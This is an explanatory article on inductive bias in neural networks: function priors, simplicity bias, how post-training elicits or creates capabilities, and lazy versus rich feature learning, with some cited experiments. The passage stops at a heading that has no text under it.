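# Pre-structured representations and how learned systems acquire goals and capabilities

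## What does it mean for a learner to start with structure?

Pre-structured representations are internal patterns that a learning system has, or is disposed to form, before a given stretch of training begins. The subject belongs partly to machine learning and partly to an old philosophical argument about what a mind brings to its experience. The main question is how much of a trained system's abilities, and of the goals it tends to pursue, developed from these earlier patterns and how much was newly created by training.

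The systems discussed here are mostly artificial neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input such as an image or a piece of text enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by some of the weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear operation and passes the result on. The layers, connections and operations make up the architecture, which stays fixed while training changes the weights. A training program runs the network on an example, measures the error in the output, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times. Setting the weights' starting values is called initialization, and engineers usually draw these values at random.

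Large language models, the networks behind current chatbots and software agents, are trained in phases. In pretraining, the first and largest phase, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of text. The resulting base model continues any text it receives and has no particular job. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. Developers either give it example answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), or let it produce its own answers, score them, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely (reinforcement learning). Improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report. So it matters a good deal whether post-training adds abilities or mostly brings out those the model gained in pretraining.

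### Representations, capabilities and goals

A representation is a pattern of internal activity that stands for some property of the input and that later computation uses. Suppose a pattern in one layer grows stronger whenever a sentence is in the past tense, and later layers use it to choose verb endings. That pattern represents tense. If no later computation used it, it would only correlate with tense.

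A capability is a kind of task that a system can complete under stated conditions, such as a given number of attempts. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines it formally, requiring that the average score over a distribution of questions and prompts stay well above a baseline and that small rewordings not destroy it. A single item is poor evidence for or against a capability because, as *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes, a model can fail it due to ambiguous wording or a fault in the program that reads its answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead sets two thresholds on the probability of success. Below the lower one, which is close to zero, a task is practically impossible for the model, and above the higher one, the model solves it reliably. It is hardest to tell whether training created an ability when the task falls between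 the two and the model sometimes gets it right.

Here, a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably tends towards across different situations. A system can have a goal in this sense without wanting or feeling anything. A strong chess program has the capability to lose on purpose, since it could do so if someone reversed its scoring, but its goal is to win because its play tends towards winning from almost any position.

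### Why data alone do not settle the outcome

A function that takes three bits and returns yes or no has eight possible inputs. Each input can get either answer, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. Suppose a learner is shown that the correct answer is no for 000, 001 and 010, and yes for 101, 110 and 111. The two inputs it has not seen, 011 and 100, could each get either answer, so four of the 256 functions fit what it has seen.

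| Rule that fits all six examples | Answer for 011 | Answer for 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes if the first bit is 1 | no | yes |
| Yes if at least two bits are 1 | yes | no |
| Yes if the first bit is 1 and so is at least one other | no | no |
| Yes if the first bit is 1, or both of the others are | yes | yes |

A learner with no preference among the four functions can only guess. Averaged over the four, any guess gets one of the two unseen inputs right, the same as flipping a coin. More examples help only with the inputs they cover. With 20 bits there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, so after a million different labelled examples, $2^{48576}$ functions still fit.

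The textbook section *7.6 Limitations* shows that a set of n examples fixes n of the function's answers and leaves the rest free, so a learner that treats every function as equally likely can only memorize. Learning works in practice because some functions are far more common in the world than others, and a learner does well when it happens to favor the common ones. The most common preference is for the simplest rule that fits the data. This preference is not fully neutral, because simplicity depends on the language the rules are written in. "The first bit is 1" looks simplest in the table because the table describes inputs bit by bit. In a language with a single symbol for "most of them", the majority rule would be just as short.

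Machine-learning researchers call such a preference an inductive bias. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the factors other than the data that influence which solutions a network finds. A blank slate in the strict sense would be a learner with no inductive bias, and the three-bit example shows how little such a learner could do.

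Philosophers debated this question long before machines could learn. In *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Locke asked readers to suppose that the mind begins as "white paper, void of all characters", and argued that experience supplies all the materials of reason and knowledge. Leibniz, in his reply, *New Essays on Human Understanding*, objected that the senses give us only instances, and that no number of instances can establish that a general truth must hold. The Greeks and Romans had always seen day turn into night within twenty-four hours, but that rule fails near the North Pole. Leibniz was concerned with the necessary truths of logic and mathematics, which are harder to establish than a prediction about the next case, but both require going beyond the instances observed. He compared the mind to a block of marble whose veins mark out the figure of Hercules. A sculptor still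 has to expose and polish the veins, but the block is more suited to that figure than to others, and in this sense Hercules is innate in it.

Locke and Leibniz were closer than their images of the mind suggest. Locke compared the mind to blank paper, with no inborn ideas, but he allowed it powers "intrinsical and proper to itself" and a fitness to receive impressions. Leibniz noticed this, suspected that Locke's view was fundamentally the same as his own, and remarked that no page is perfectly uniform. Having inborn powers but no inborn ideas is also a fair description of an untrained neural network.

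### Where the structure can sit

Some of a network's structure is in its architecture and in the rule that adjusts its weights. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it can detect a pattern anywhere in the image once it has learned to detect it in one place. These networks learn to classify images from less data than networks that connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next.

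The initial weights are another source of structure, even when they are random, because random weights make some functions much more likely than others. Consider a single unit that reads two bits, multiplies each by its own weight, and answers yes if the sum is above zero. Suppose both weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Of the sixteen possible yes/no functions of two bits, the unit computes "yes if either bit is 1" with probability 1/4, "always no" with probability 1/4, and four others with probability 1/8 each. It never computes the remaining ten, which include "yes only if both bits are 1". A network's function prior is the probability, for each function, that randomly drawn weights make the network compute it. In deep networks, this prior favours simple functions, according to work by Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis cited in the forum essay *What is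 there in the neural network before learning happens ?*.

A learner can also start with weights left by earlier training. A language model, for example, enters post-training with the weights pretraining produced and whatever representations they support. In a small-scale experiment, Bencomo and colleagues measured how much difference earlier training can make. Their networks had to learn a rule about 16 objects, each described by four two-valued features such as colour and shape, from a few labelled examples. Given five labelled objects, a transformer, the type of architecture most language models use, reached about 70% accuracy after 200 training steps from random weights. The same architecture reached about 86% after a single step when the researchers had first tuned its starting point on many other rules of the same kind, a procedure known as meta-learning. Differences between architectures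 also shrank, with scores ranging from 64% to 73% with random starts and from 82% to 86% with tuned ones. The starting weights were not the only cause of the improvement, because the procedure also tuned the size and direction of the learning step. Every architecture did badly on problems far from those in the earlier training.

### Learning from scratch is not starting blank

People often use "learning from scratch" and "blank slate" as if they meant the same. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, separates them in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, an essay he last revised in January 2026. On his definition, a system learns from scratch if its outputs are useless at first, no better than chance, and become useful only as it learns. This puts no limit on the built-in machinery. The system may come with elaborate rules for changing its connections, a detailed wiring plan, and learning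 rates that differ from part to part; fifty thousand different learning algorithms in fifty thousand parts of the brain's cortex would still qualify. (Whether the cortex does learn from scratch, as Byrnes believes, is a separate and disputed matter.)

His everyday examples include a randomly initialized network and an empty flash drive, both useless at the start. A drive that stores the six answers from the table can return those six but has no answer for 011. A network trained on the same six will also give some answer for 011, and that answer has to come from its inductive bias. So the network learns from scratch without being a blank slate, while the drive is about as close to a blank slate as a physical device gets. A pretrained model entering post-training is neither learning from scratch nor a blank slate, since its outputs are already useful. Whether a given chatbot "learned from scratch"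 therefore depends on whether one starts counting before pretraining or after it.

### Elicitation, composition and construction

Suppose a model fails at a task before some phase of training and succeeds after it. The training may have led the model to produce reliably a behaviour it could already produce, which is elicitation. It may have combined skills or concepts the model already had into a new procedure, which is composition. Or it may have formed a representation or skill that had no usable precursor, which is construction. The test score rises in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires examining the earlier model.

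To detect elicitation, one checks whether the earlier model ever produces the behaviour. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, show why rare successes matter so much. Reinforcement learning on language models often maximizes a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The best solution to that problem is

$$q(y|x) \propto p_0(y|x)\, \exp\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

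where $p_0$ is the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $q$ is the probability after training, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Training of this kind multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. To put invented numbers on it: the base model gives the right answer 0.1% of the time and a popular wrong one 50% of the time, the rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The factor is then about 22,000, and odds of 500 to 1 against the right answer become about 44 to 1 in its favour. On a test that allows one attempt this looks like a new ability. Yet a thousand attempts by the base model would have turned up the right answer at least once with a probability of 63%.

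Li and Liu distinguish elicitation from creation by what a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training, a set they call its accessible support. Elicitation shifts probability inside that set, and creation enlarges it. They don't draw the line at zero probability, even though multiplication can't raise a zero, because language models give almost every string of text some tiny probability. An answer with a probability of one in a trillion is still outside the practical reach of a million samples. Any claim of elicitation or creation therefore has to include the budget, since two researchers with different budgets can reach different conclusions about the same model and both be right. A sign of elicitation that is easier to check is that a better prompt, or a direct adjustment of the model's internal activity, brings out the behaviour without training.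 *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls such capabilities latent, and calls those that need explicit training absent.

With composition, by contrast, the earlier model can perform each part alone but fails at the whole within the budget, and after training it succeeds even on combinations that the training did not include. Another test is to withhold a part and see whether the same training still works. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did roughly this. The paper used invented biographies, so that no pretraining text could contain the answers, and asked a small language model questions that required combining a fact stored in its weights with a fact in the prompt. A model that had learned the two skills separately scored only 24% to 35% on the combined questions. Reinforcement learning on combined questions then improved its scores greatly, including on questions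 about relations that its earlier question-and-answer training had left out. When models lacked one or both skills, the same reinforcement learning did not generalize well across all the tests.

So the parts are necessary here, but not sufficient. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that practice on single steps left performance near the base model's level on tasks that mix different kinds of step. The model also had to learn to switch between skills and to turn the output of one into a suitable input for the next.

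Construction is the hardest to establish because the evidence for it is a failure to find either the whole skill or its parts in the earlier model. No prompt brings them out, and a search of the model's internal activity finds no representation that the new skill could have taken over. A search that was not thorough enough would give the same result. Li and Liu give a reason to doubt that reward alone could construct a skill. If the model never produces anything like the target behaviour, there is nothing for the reward to reinforce, and the missing material has to come from new data, tools, search or some other change in the process. Whether a skill counts as constructed also depends on how finely one divides it. Any skill can be broken down into things the model could already do, such as recognizing letters or adding two digits, and at that level every construction is a composition. A claim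 of composition or construction therefore means little without a list of the parts and the level of detail used to identify them.

### Goals can have a different history from capabilities

Nothing guarantees that a system acquires its goals in the way it acquires its abilities. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge what a good song sounds like but has no recipe for singing one. The bird gets there by trial and error. Its standard was present from the start, and its skill was not. A language model might turn out the other way round, with most of its skills in place after pretraining and its steadier aims added later. Or pretraining might supply the material for both, since human text is full of characters with aims of their own and a model that predicts text learns to imitate them. (Such a simulated character is a persona.)

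Goals also need a different test from capabilities. One success in a thousand attempts is real evidence that a model has a capability, but one output in a thousand that expresses a goal is almost no evidence that the model has that goal. A base model sampled often enough will write both a saint's speech and a poisoner's, which shows that it can portray both aims. A goal is a reliable tendency, so a useful test compares how the model tends to behave before and after training, across many situations that allow different behaviour.

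Goals also depend on representations. Curing Alzheimer's disease, Byrnes's example, involves abstract concepts, and a system that learns from scratch has to form them before its behaviour can tend towards anything they describe. Once formed, a concept is unlabelled in the learned weights, alongside others that resemble it. As in the three-bit problem, several of them may fit the training rewards equally well, though here they describe outcomes rather than yes-or-no answers.

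## What does a neural network favour before any training?

A network's function prior, the probability that random starting weights make it compute a given function, has an exact definition. Let θ stand for all of a network's weights and f for a function, meaning a complete table of answers to every possible input. Then

$$P(f) = \int \mathbf{1}[N_\theta = f]\; p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the distribution from which engineers draw the starting weights, and the bracketed term is 1 if a network with weights θ computes f and 0 otherwise. Researchers estimate P(f) by brute force. They draw weights, run the network on every input, write down the table of answers, and repeat this millions of times to see how often each table turns up.

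To ask whether simple functions turn up more often, they need a measure of simplicity. A function of seven bits has 128 possible inputs, so its table is a string of 128 zeros and ones. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. No procedure can calculate this length for every string, so researchers use compressibility instead, usually with a Lempel-Ziv measure, a relative of the methods behind zip files. A string of 128 zeros scores very low and a string of 128 coin flips scores high. Writing K(f) for this score, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis found in 2018 that the prior stays below an exponential ceiling:

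$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the upper bound on the probability of f. A complex function therefore cannot be common under random weights, though a simple one may still be rare.

One way to see why random weights behave like this is to treat them as a long run of coin flips that the architecture turns into a function. If ten particular flips landing the right way is enough to produce a function, whatever the others are, that function has a probability of at least $2^{-10}$, about one in a thousand. A function that needs a hundred flips to land the right way is far rarer. The coding theorem makes this link between short descriptions and high probability precise for general-purpose computers, but for neural networks the bound is an observed regularity that fits a looser version of the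 theorem.

### Why a mild bias is not enough

Simple functions are few. The number of strings with complexity K grows roughly as $2^K$, so almost any function picked at random has a table that looks like coin flips. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, use this to explain how strong a preference for simplicity has to be. Multiply the number of functions at complexity K by the probability of each, treating the ceiling as if networks reached it. The total probability of getting some function of that complexity is then proportional to

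$$2^{K} \times 2^{-aK} = 2^{(1-a)K}$$

If a is 1, the two exponentials cancel, and random weights produce every level of complexity about equally often. If a is 0.8, a single function with K = 100 is about a trillion times less likely than one with K = 50, but the functions with K = 100 are together about a thousand times more likely because there are so many more of them.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows what this does to learning. Suppose the true rule has complexity 20, the table has 128 entries, and a wrong function matches each training example by luck half the time. After m examples, the wrong functions that still fit have a combined weight of about $2^{(1-a)K-m}$ at each level of K, while the true rule keeps its original weight of $2^{-20a}$. Summing over the levels, the true rule outweighs all its rivals together after roughly 27 examples if a is 1, and after roughly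 45 if a is 0.8. If a is 0, which makes all functions equally likely, it does not get ahead until the examples have covered the whole table. (Some arguments about which goals training would produce also begin by counting possibilities, and they depend on the same question of weighting.)

### The seven-bit experiment

Earlier studies had found a bias towards simplicity in untrained networks but could not weaken it, so some other property of the networks might have explained why they generalize well. Mingard and colleagues found that they could vary the bias by changing the size of the weights. They used fully connected networks with ten layers of 40 units, large enough to compute any of the $2^{128}$ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions of seven bits. Each unit applied a nonlinear activation function, tanh, to its weighted sum, giving a number between −1 and 1. In deep tanh networks with large weights,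 small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs produce unrelated outputs. Physicists call this regime chaotic, and the bias towards simplicity is weaker there.

The team drew random weights 10⁸ times at each of several scales from 1 to 8, where the scale is the width of the bell curve from which the weights come. At scale 1, random networks computed functions of every complexity about equally often, as a = 1 predicts. At scale 8, most random networks computed complex functions. Each of the simplest functions was still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions outnumbered them by an even larger factor. With ReLU, a more common activation function that replaces negative sums with zero, the weight scale hardly affected the prior.

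They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks got every training answer right, and tested them on the other 64. For any such training set, $2^{64}$ functions fit, about 2 × 10¹⁹, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance. On simple targets, networks that started at scale 8 made many more errors than networks that started at scale 1. Over 1,000 random starts per target, the scale-1 networks most often ended on a function simpler than the target, whereas the scale-8 networks typically ended on more complex ones. Both did badly on very complex targets, as expected, because no learner beats any other when averaged over all possible targets.

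In a further test, the researchers discarded any solution above a complexity limit. The random learner's error grew in proportion to the limit. The scale-1 network's error barely changed once the limit was above the target's complexity. Without the limit, the network could have learned a huge number of complicated functions that fit the data, but it almost never did.

Changing the weight scale also changes how training proceeds, so the poor results at scale 8 could have been a failure of training. To check this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome without training any networks. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits all m random examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If it is wrong on a tenth of inputs, it has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 examples. For the best functions at each complexity, they multiplied the probability of fitting the training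 examples by the prior probability of that complexity. The predictions reproduced the main features of what trained networks learned, across three targets and several training set sizes. This is good evidence that, in this system, the prior accounts for most of the difference between the two scales.

The evidence from images is weaker. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, larger initial weights and more layers again led to more errors, and the prior also shifted towards complex functions. But these systems are too big for the full calculation, and the team had to use a different measure of complexity, so the argument relies on the results resembling those from smaller systems.

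### Is one small system enough?

In the published *Peer Review File*, Referee 2 objected that the combination of seven variables, ten layers and 40 units was "extremely unrealistic" and proposed a title restricted to exactly that case. The researchers compared their choice to the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that helped physicists learn how magnetism works despite being much simpler than any real material. They wanted to explain why networks with ample room to overfit do not do so, and their small network already showed this behaviour. They also pointed to calculations for infinitely wide networks, which gave very similar results, and later added a test with 128 bits. In that test, an ordinary network generalized on simple functions but not complex ones, and networks with slightly larger initial weights did not generalize at all. Referee 2 maintained the objection despite these responses.

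Referee 4 objected that existing theory about infinitely wide networks, including the neural tangent kernel, already predicts how well such networks generalize, so perhaps the puzzle was mostly solved. The authors replied that this theory can be used to calculate the error from how well a network suits a task, but does not explain why networks suit so many real tasks. Explaining that requires considering all the functions a network could have learned but didn't. Referee 4 accepted this and recommended publication.

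The replies address network size better than network type. The networks in these tests were fully connected, and none of the tests measured the prior of a transformer that learns from text. Mingard and colleagues also limit their claim to why large networks generalize at all. They suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that the training algorithm adds.

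A bias can also be too strong. Mingard (2025) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, that across many models and datasets the prior follows Zipf's law, so the second most probable function is about half as likely as the first and the hundredth about a hundredth as likely. He argues that efficient learning requires a prior close to this shape, because a flatter prior leaves some error and a steeper one underfits many targets.

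### Simple in what sense?

The parity rule, "yes if the number of ones is odd", is short in English and easy to program. In his thesis, Mingard also analysed networks with discrete weights, which correspond exactly to logical formulas of the form "(this and this) or (that and that)". No function needs a longer formula of this kind than parity. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so every clause must include every bit, and with seven bits the formula needs 64 clauses of seven terms each. These networks generalized badly on parity even with additional examples. Which three-bit rule looked simplest depended on the language used to describe it, and here the architecture in effect fixes the language.

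Smoothness is another kind of simplicity. One can write almost any curve as a sum of slow and fast waves. Networks with the usual activation functions tend to fit the slow waves first, which researchers call spectral bias, or the frequency principle. In a simplified picture, each training step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error in each wave, and the fraction is larger for slow waves. Suppose a step removes 1% of the error in a slow wave and 0.01% of the error in a fast one. After 500 steps, less than 1% of the slow error is left, but 95% of the fast error is. If training stops there, the network has learned the broad trend but little of the fast variation. This helps it ignore noise, but can also make it miss real patterns that vary quickly.

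Spectral bias concerns the order in which training corrects errors, whereas the function prior concerns what random weights compute before training. Both favour functions that change little between similar inputs, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) collects several more definitions of a simple function or feature, including the number of straight pieces in the boundary between yes and no, the size of the smallest model that can learn the function, and how easily the feature can be read from an untrained network. Paren expects these measures to agree in most practical cases, because they all reflect how much information it takes to describe a function. They can disagree, however, as they do for parity.

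### Design choices set the bias, and it can hurt

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, altered a network's preference for simplicity by changing only the activation function, so the preference is not an unavoidable result of training. They represented this function as straight segments joining about 50 adjustable points, which let it take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights with the activation function fixed, and an outer loop then adjusted the function to improve accuracy on examples held out from training. Repeating this with new weights and new splits of the data prevented the function from adapting to one particular set of starting weights or one split.

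For image classification, the search yielded almost no improvement. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at a curve very like GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. The team suggests that these functions suit image tasks because the field chose them by trial and error, largely on such tasks.

Other tasks gave different results. When the team trained networks to output a digit's value as a number, using the same images, the learned activation functions did clearly better than ReLU, and the trained networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, an older method that splits data by thresholds, and learned activation functions closed the gap. In a table, a small change in the input, such as from Friday to Saturday, can change the answer abruptly, and a bias towards smooth functions makes such changes harder to fit. On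 addition modulo 27, where the count restarts after the last number as on a clock, networks with learned activation functions reached good test accuracy about ten times faster.

The clearest case of harm involved shortcuts. The team paired handwritten digits with photographs so that, in training, either part of the image predicted the correct label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit, the easier part. When only the photograph was informative, their accuracy was no better than the 10% expected by chance. An activation function tuned for the photographs made the networks use them more, though accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on photographs alone. With enough further training, the networks returned to relying mainly on the digits.

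Because the search tuned each activation function to its task, some improvement over ReLU was to be expected. The specific evidence against favouring simplicity is that higher complexity went with higher accuracy, which Teney and colleagues found for the number-prediction tasks but not for ordinary classification. Even there, complexity doesn't fully explain accuracy. On one set of images, networks of equal complexity reached different accuracies depending on the activation function, so their inductive biases must have differed in something other than complexity.

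### The same question for transformers

These were small, plain networks. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, applied a similar method to small transformers, replacing the nonlinear steps with learned ones and then retraining from scratch. On decimal addition and nested arithmetic, the new designs learned two to three times faster than a standard transformer. Standard transformers trained to copy sequences of up to ten symbols failed completely on much longer ones. A tuned design could copy longer sequences than the standard one, but it did not solve the problem. A design tuned for one of these tasks often did worse than the standard transformer on the others.

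The gains on language were small, with the best designs mostly improving next-word prediction by less than one percentage point on a collection of simple children's stories. Designs tuned for one text collection worked about as well on others, including computer code. The standard transformer's built-in preferences therefore seem to suit text fairly well and arithmetic poorly. But the models were tiny by current standards, and the team accepts that differences between architectures may vanish with more data.

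Paren compared transformers with plain fully connected networks on a version of parity in which only about half the bits count and the learner has to discover which. Lengthening the string makes the rule harder to find, and flipping some labels at random makes it less reliable. The transformers coped better with wrong labels but struggled to learn long rules, even highly reliable ones. The plain networks showed the opposite pattern and improved steadily with more data. A stronger bias towards simplicity in the transformers would explain both results, because random label errors are themselves a complex pattern. But at the same width setting the transformers had about 35 times as many weights, and only they were trained with weight decay and dropout, two techniques that discourage overfitting and may account for some of the robustness to noise.

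### Does the initial bias survive training?

The work described so far doesn't show how much a network's starting point still matters at the end of a modern training run. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested one part of this question in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* by training ResNets, a standard type of convolutional image network, on CIFAR-10. They used 25 starting weight scales between 0.1 and 2.5, with ten random starts at each. If the starting scale no longer matters by the end of training, final test accuracy should be the same at every scale.

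The result depended on the training procedure. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts the weights in one step per batch of examples. With plain SGD and small steps, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although all these networks got more than 99.5% of the training examples right. Adam and its relatives, which adapt the step size for each weight, reduced the gap to between four and five percentage points. A standard, well-tuned SGD recipe eliminated it and gave the best accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

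| Training procedure, with batches of 128 images | Spread in test accuracy across starting scales |
|---|---|
| SGD, small steps, 300 passes through the data | 26.5 points |
| The same for 5,000 passes | about 26 points |
| Adam, AdamW and Muon, small steps | 4.3, 4.7 and 4.0 points |
| SGD, steps ten times larger | 23.8 points |
| SGD, steps ten times larger, strong weight decay | 0.3 points |
| Well-tuned SGD: large steps, momentum, weight decay, altered copies of images | 0.0 points |

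Longer training on its own made almost no difference. Das and colleagues explain why with a model whose output is the product of its only two weights, a and b. Suppose the correct output is 1. If training moves the weights in infinitely small steps, a² and b² change at the same rate, so a² − b² stays constant. A start at a = b = 0.5 ends at a = b = 1, while a start at a = 3 and b = 0 ends near a = 3.02 and b = 0.33. Both give the correct output, but the final weights still depend on the starting weights. In a network with many inputs, different final weights can also produce different answers to new examples.

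Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, makes the difference a² − b² fade. So does the irregularity of taking finite steps on small batches, but much more slowly. The team therefore measures training time by the total strength of these effects. With step size η, batch size B and weight decay λ, the two totals are

$$T_{\text{SGD}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum \eta^2, \qquad T_{\text{decay}} = \lambda \sum \eta$$

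where the sums run over all training steps. For slow SGD, the first total was about 0.0007 after 300 passes and still only 0.012 after 5,000. For weight decay, a total of about 0.9 left a spread of 17 points, and a total of about 4.7 brought it below one point. For Adam-type methods the relevant total is simply the sum of the step sizes, which grows much faster than the sum of their squares. The formulas come from simple linear models, and Das and colleagues use them to organize their results without claiming to have proved them for real networks.

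They conclude that the bias towards simplicity that matters in practice comes from the training procedure and not from the network's initial state. Their experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because they varied only the scale of the starting weights. Every run of a given network had the same layers, connections and activation functions, so any bias those produce could not show up as a difference between runs.

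Changing the scale may also have changed the function prior only slightly. The networks used batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard size. Multiplying all the weights before it by ten leaves its output almost unchanged, so networks with large and small starting weights begin by computing nearly the same functions. But a training step alters large weights proportionally less than small ones, so the 26.5 points may mostly reflect differences in how the networks learned. In the seven-bit tanh networks, by contrast, the weight scale did change the prior.

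Testing whether architectural bias survives training requires varying the architecture and training each version fully. The 2025 experiments by Teney and colleagues come closer to this. Networks that differed only in their activation function learned to use different halves of the same images. The initial bias from the activation function therefore affected what they learned, although the difference faded with long enough training.

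## Does training find features or build them?

Each hidden unit in a network computes a quantity from the input, which researchers call a feature. Before training, these features are random mixtures of the input. Learning theorists call training lazy if it leaves the features nearly unchanged and changes only how the network combines them, and rich if it changes the features themselves.

### Lazy and rich training

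A network with two weights is enough to show the difference. Its hidden unit multiplies the input x by a weight a, and its output multiplies the result by a weight b. Subtracting the starting output makes the network begin at zero:

$$f(x) = (ab - a_0b_0)\,x$$

Suppose the correct output is x, so training has to raise the product ab by 1. If both weights start at 10, the product goes from 100 to 101, and each weight ends near 10.05, a change of half a percent. If both start at 0.1, the product goes from 0.01 to 1.01, and each weight grows about tenfold, to 1.005, yet this network ends up computing the same function as the first.

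A feature with one input can only get stronger or weaker during training, but a feature with two inputs can also change what it represents. Suppose the hidden unit computes $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$ and the correct output is $x_1$. If the weights start at $a_1 = 6$ and $a_2 = 8$, with an output weight of $b = 10$, training in very small steps ends with $a_1 \approx 6.08$ and $a_2 \approx 7.98$. The unit still responds more to the irrelevant input $x_2$ than to $x_1$. The output is correct because the network subtracts what it computed at the start, so it can reuse its random feature with only small changes. If all three starting weights are divided by 100, training ends with $a_1 \approx 1.00$ and $a_2 \approx 0.01$, and the unit has become a new feature that detects $x_1$.

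While the weights barely move, a straight-line approximation describes the network well:

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x; w_0)}{\partial w_p}\,(w_p - w_{0,p})$$

Each derivative measures how much the output for x would change if weight p changed a little. In this approximation the derivatives are fixed features, which the starting weights determine, and training only chooses how much of each to add. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, combined the derivatives into a measure of how similar two inputs are to the network:

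$$\Theta(x, x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w_p}$$

If Θ is large for two inputs, correcting the output for one also shifts the output for the other. When training minimizes squared error on N examples in very small steps, the output for any input x changes at the rate

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Theta(x, x_i)\,\bigl(f(x_i) - y_i\bigr)$$

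where $y_i$ is the correct output for example $x_i$. Normally Θ changes along with the weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that in fully connected networks it stops changing as the layers become infinitely wide. In that limit it does not even depend on which random weights the network drew, only on their scale, the depth and the activation function. Training such a network is the same as using an older statistical method, kernel regression, with a similarity measure fixed before any data arrive. In the first two-weight example, Θ is (a² + b²)xx′. It rises by 1% when the weights start at 10 and about a hundredfold when they start at 0.1.

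That example has only one hidden unit, so great width cannot be the only cause of lazy training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that the underlying cause is scale. For squared error, training is lazy if

$$\kappa = \|f(w_0) - y\| \cdot \frac{\|D^2 f(w_0)\|}{\|D f(w_0)\|^2} \ll 1$$

The first factor in κ is how far the output still has to move, and the fraction compares how quickly the derivatives change with how strongly the output already responds to the weights. For inputs of size 1, the two-weight network has κ = 0.005 when it starts at 10 and κ = 50 when it starts at 0.1. Multiplying the output by a large enough constant makes almost any smooth model lazy, provided the output starts near zero. The criterion depends only on how the model behaves close to its starting weights, so it applies to pretrained weights as well as random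 ones.

### What image networks lose when their features stay fixed

Chizat and colleagues tested whether practical networks train lazily by multiplying the output of VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, by constants of up to ten million before training it on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They also measured the share of units that switched on for the same images before and after training. A share near 100% is a strong sign of lazy training. Test accuracy fell as the constant grew, then levelled off. In a second experiment, they widened VGG-11 and a ResNet, which usually improves such networks, and trained each both ordinarily and lazily. VGG-11 reached 89.7% accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% with lazy training, while the ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%.

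The lazy networks got only 61% and 55% of their own training images right, so part of this gap comes from trouble fitting the data rather than from the quality of the features. The team attributes this trouble to the linearized problem being badly conditioned, meaning that gradient descent makes much slower progress on some parts of it than on others. They also cite other groups' better results with fixed features, including 77.4% for a lazy network with a specially designed architecture and 84.2% for a method that only learns how to weight random features. On small photographs, then, methods using random features can classify most images correctly, but they still make noticeably more errors than those using learned features.

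Earlier work on vision suggested the same. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, recount that Jarrett and colleagues combined the outputs of a single random convolutional layer and did about as well as fully trained networks of the time. Saxe and colleagues later found that changing the architecture improved results more than training did. Although the filters in these networks were random, people had designed the convolutional architecture.

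Researchers have also reported single units in untrained vision networks that respond more strongly to faces, or to a particular number of dots, than to other images. The strength of this evidence depends on how the experimenters select the units. In a network with 40,000 units, a test that a random unit passes 1% of the time produces about 400 "selective" units by luck, so the units need to pass again on new images. The units may also be responding to something simpler, such as the total dark area, which tends to grow with the number of dots. And a selective unit is not yet a representation in the sense used here, because the untrained layers after it do nothing useful with its signal.

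### Do larger networks become lazier?

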